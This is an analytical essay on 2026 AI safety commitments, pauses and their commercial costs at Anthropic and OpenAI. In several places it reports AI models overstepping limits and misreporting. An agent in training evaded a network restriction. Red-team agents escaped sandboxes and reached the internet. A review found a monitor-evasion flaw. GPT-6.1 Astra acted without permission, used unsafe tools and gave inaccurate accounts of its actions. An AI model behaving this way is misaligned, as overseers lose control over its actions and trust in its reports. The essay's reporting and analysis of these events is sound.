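Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy named levels of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and listed the safeguards Anthropic had to have in place at each level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards couldn't keep up.

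That commitment lasted 29 months, until Anthropic replaced it with a weaker one on 24 February 2026. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, the company now promises to delay dangerous work "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the levels had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't establish that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models came out before the studies finished. Second, the US government had come to favour competitiveness over safety rules. Third, a single company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently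 not possible", and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies.

None of these reasons is a measured loss of customers. Anthropic says that the safeguards it introduced in May 2025, mainly filters against chemical and biological weapons, came at "reasonable costs", and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first policy. Its experience up to 2026 suggests that moderate restraint was manageable and that rivals partly copied it. Anthropic based the change on a forecast that stricter safeguards would be much harder to adopt alone. It rewrote the policy before reaching the levels that required those safeguards, so the effects of a pause are unknown.

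The new condition still explicitly depends on how a company compares with its competitors. A company just behind the leader has no lead, so this wording would not require it to stop. If the top two developers both adopted the condition and neither believed it was well ahead, neither would have to stop. Anthropic also judges its own lead.

People disagree about how firm the old promise was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, points out that the policy always let the company revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. It concedes that it was easy to get a different impression and that Anthropic was responsible for that. A critic commenting on the post recalled hearing from Anthropic employees, on more than a dozen occasions, that the policy did bind the company. The disagreement matters because a promise of restraint can slow rivals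 only if they believe it.

By October, Anthropic had filed a prospectus in preparation for selling shares to the public. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets it to mean that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever others do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. On his reading, Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. This expectation is close to the critics' argument against restriction, and it comes from a company with an unusual interest in safety. But the source is a prospectus, in which a company has to disclose risks to investors.

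### The dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Defense Department, under terms that ruled out using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and negotiations broke down. On 27 February 2026, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. That label had historically been reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). The label required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic.

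Hours later, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide models for classified networks. Axios reports that OpenAI claimed to share many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics thought the agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens. In late March, the military was still using Claude in a bombing campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

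The courts have split over the designation. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, suspended it in March and blocked it permanently on 27 August, ruling that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different rule. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the department can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic said it might seek further review. By then, keeping its two limits had left it in conflict with the department for seven months.

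The direct loss of revenue was probably small. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to a Reuters report on its prospectus cited in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that the dispute may cause "material revenue losses", since it might put off commercial customers and partners. Some consumers initially reacted the other way, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts within days. But downloads aren't revenue, and the dispute's effect on later sales is hard to isolate. In June, the Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic temporarily disabled both models for every customer. Mowshowitz notes that the company's very fast growth slowed in the third quarter, but the filing lists too many other events to attribute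 the slowdown to the two use limits.

For this buyer, the restriction made the product worse. The appeals court's majority accepted that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing work the department considered necessary. Lin had found that Anthropic had no hidden access to models already running in national security systems, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Since controls outside a model are easier to check than trained limits, the form of a restriction may affect how much buyers trust it.

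Such a limit would normally do a company less harm than this case suggests. Lin accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier. If it had done only that, Anthropic would have lost one contract, and other firms would not have been ordered to stop dealing with it.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It announced this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned training run was still on hold that day and restarted on 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued.

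During and after the pause, engineers isolated the training environments from the internet and from one another, and extended monitoring of models' reasoning and actions. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and reported that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, though the share varies a lot between tasks. This is a safety tax, measured at a leading developer in 2026. It is twice the 10% that Leike feared might be prohibitive in a competitive market, but it applies to only some of OpenAI's computing. If 40% of the company's computing were monitored, its total computing would rise by 8%.

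Customers also bear some of the burden. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company delayed parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra, but not for how long. It also warns that the new safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks that have little to do with hacking. When this happens, a ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through a company's own software will stop.

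The evidence on whether this made the model safer is mixed. In OpenAI's tests, Astra never attacked decoy targets placed near a very hard task, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs. But the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in its own simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

The second pause was shorter but broader. On 20 September, an agent in training got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

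OpenAI used the 11 days to have teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet through previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training. The pause therefore provided some protection, though it is less clear how much. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this.

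Rivals didn't agree to stop at the same time. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for slower development in September, but a month later Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it would slow down only if everyone else did.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October. On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved it. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision on the record. The model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

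Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved in other respects. It was better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", or giving up before a task was finished. An agent that pushes through obstacles is more useful, but it is also more likely to push through deliberate ones. Anthropic's programming tests of Fable 5.1 showed the same conflict. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," Jain said, as quoted in Rai's (2026) *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

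On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. The cancelled model could have come out on any day in October, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for an upgrade. OpenAI says the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of multistep professional work, at a fraction of the cost. Companies choose which benchmarks to advertise, but this result at least doesn't suggest that OpenAI lost its position because of the delay.

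There is less financial evidence. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its stock market listing until the following year. The article names no source for the valuation and gives no reason for the postponement, so neither can be attributed to the pauses.

Nobody can know what would have happened if OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 on time in the autumn. The company might have won customers from Anthropic for six weeks. Or an agent might have exceeded its authority inside a large client's systems, and OpenAI would have lost more than it gained.

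### Turning lost performance into lost time

A restriction usually lowers a model's performance. To compare that loss with the delay from a pause, we need to know how fast models are improving. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks into one score. If the leading score rises by about 15 points a year, a restriction that lowers a model's score by 5 points sets it back by about four months. The same loss would equal six months if the leading score rose by 10 points a year, and three months if it rose by 20.

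Four months is also about how far the leading closed American models are ahead of open-weight competitors, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A September report from Mozilla put the gap at just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. A restriction that lowered a model's score by 5 points would therefore erase nearly all of a leading closed developer's advantage over products that are often cheaper.

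OpenAI's actual delays were much smaller.

| Restriction | Delay | Equivalent at 15 points a year | Share of a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| August pause | 14 days | 0.6 points | 12% |
| September pause | 11 days | 0.5 points | 9% |
| Waiting for GPT-6.2 instead of GPT-6.1 | 17–47 days | 0.7–1.9 points | 14–39% |
| Hypothetical loss of 5 points | 122 days | 5 points | 100% |

The rows shouldn't be added, because the September pause may have caused part of the later wait. The pause figures are based on the assumption that progress stopped completely and then resumed at its old speed. The 0.6-point estimate is biased upward because smaller training runs continued in August, and downward because some work stayed on hold after the two weeks ended.

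Closed competitors may matter more than open-weight models. If a closed competitor were only a month behind, a developer could lose just 1.25 points before its lead was gone. A restriction that slows research also does more harm over time than one that only makes the product worse. With a fixed loss of 5 points, a developer stays four months behind where it would have been without the restriction. If a restriction slowed its research by 10%, it would be four months behind after 40 months, and the gap would keep growing.

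Nobody has published index scores for a divided system and a unified agent built from the same model, so the 5 points are only an illustration. Of these cases, the closest to a divided system is OpenAI's stricter isolation of its training environments, which limits what agents can reach, but each agent still handled a whole task by itself.

### Who gains when everyone has to slow down?

Closed developers lead by only four months, which gives them a commercial reason to want restrictions on their competitors. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held", but that the companies lack strong defences against cheaper rivals. He doesn't want governments to let them form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, called the timing of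 the companies' appeals for slower development "very suspicious", because Chinese open-weight models were undercutting them.

A rule can favour large companies even if it treats everyone alike. If every developer had to pay €5 million a year for an audit, that would be 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns €10 billion and 5% for one that earns €100 million. A ban on releasing a model's parameters would be even more unequal, since it would end an open developer's business without costing a closed one anything.

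The physicist Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that AI companies had spent years stalling any broad regulation, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. If he is right, the AI industry helped cause the lack of government action that partly led Anthropic to drop its promise. Anthropic says it has argued for laws requiring developers to disclose how they manage risks, but these fall well short of a compulsory pause.

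A company's warning can be correct even if it also serves the company's interests. Loke herself thinks the companies have both "safety concerns" and "commercial anxiety". Open-weight models do pose a real danger in one respect, because users can remove their trained refusals, and versions altered this way are easy to download. If a closed developer withholds a dangerous ability, an open model may offer it four months later with no refusals. But some of the strongest evidence that AI agents can escape control comes from OpenAI's closed models, so that evidence can't justify rules for open models alone.

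It helps to ask whom a proposed restriction would burden. OpenAI's pauses delayed its own research and did not burden cheaper competitors, so the criticism hardly applies to them, although a company that has just had a serious security failure has other selfish reasons to look careful. OpenAI also reportedly supports limits on China's access to advanced chips. Those limits would greatly hinder its Chinese rivals and barely affect OpenAI, so its safety arguments for them need much closer checking.
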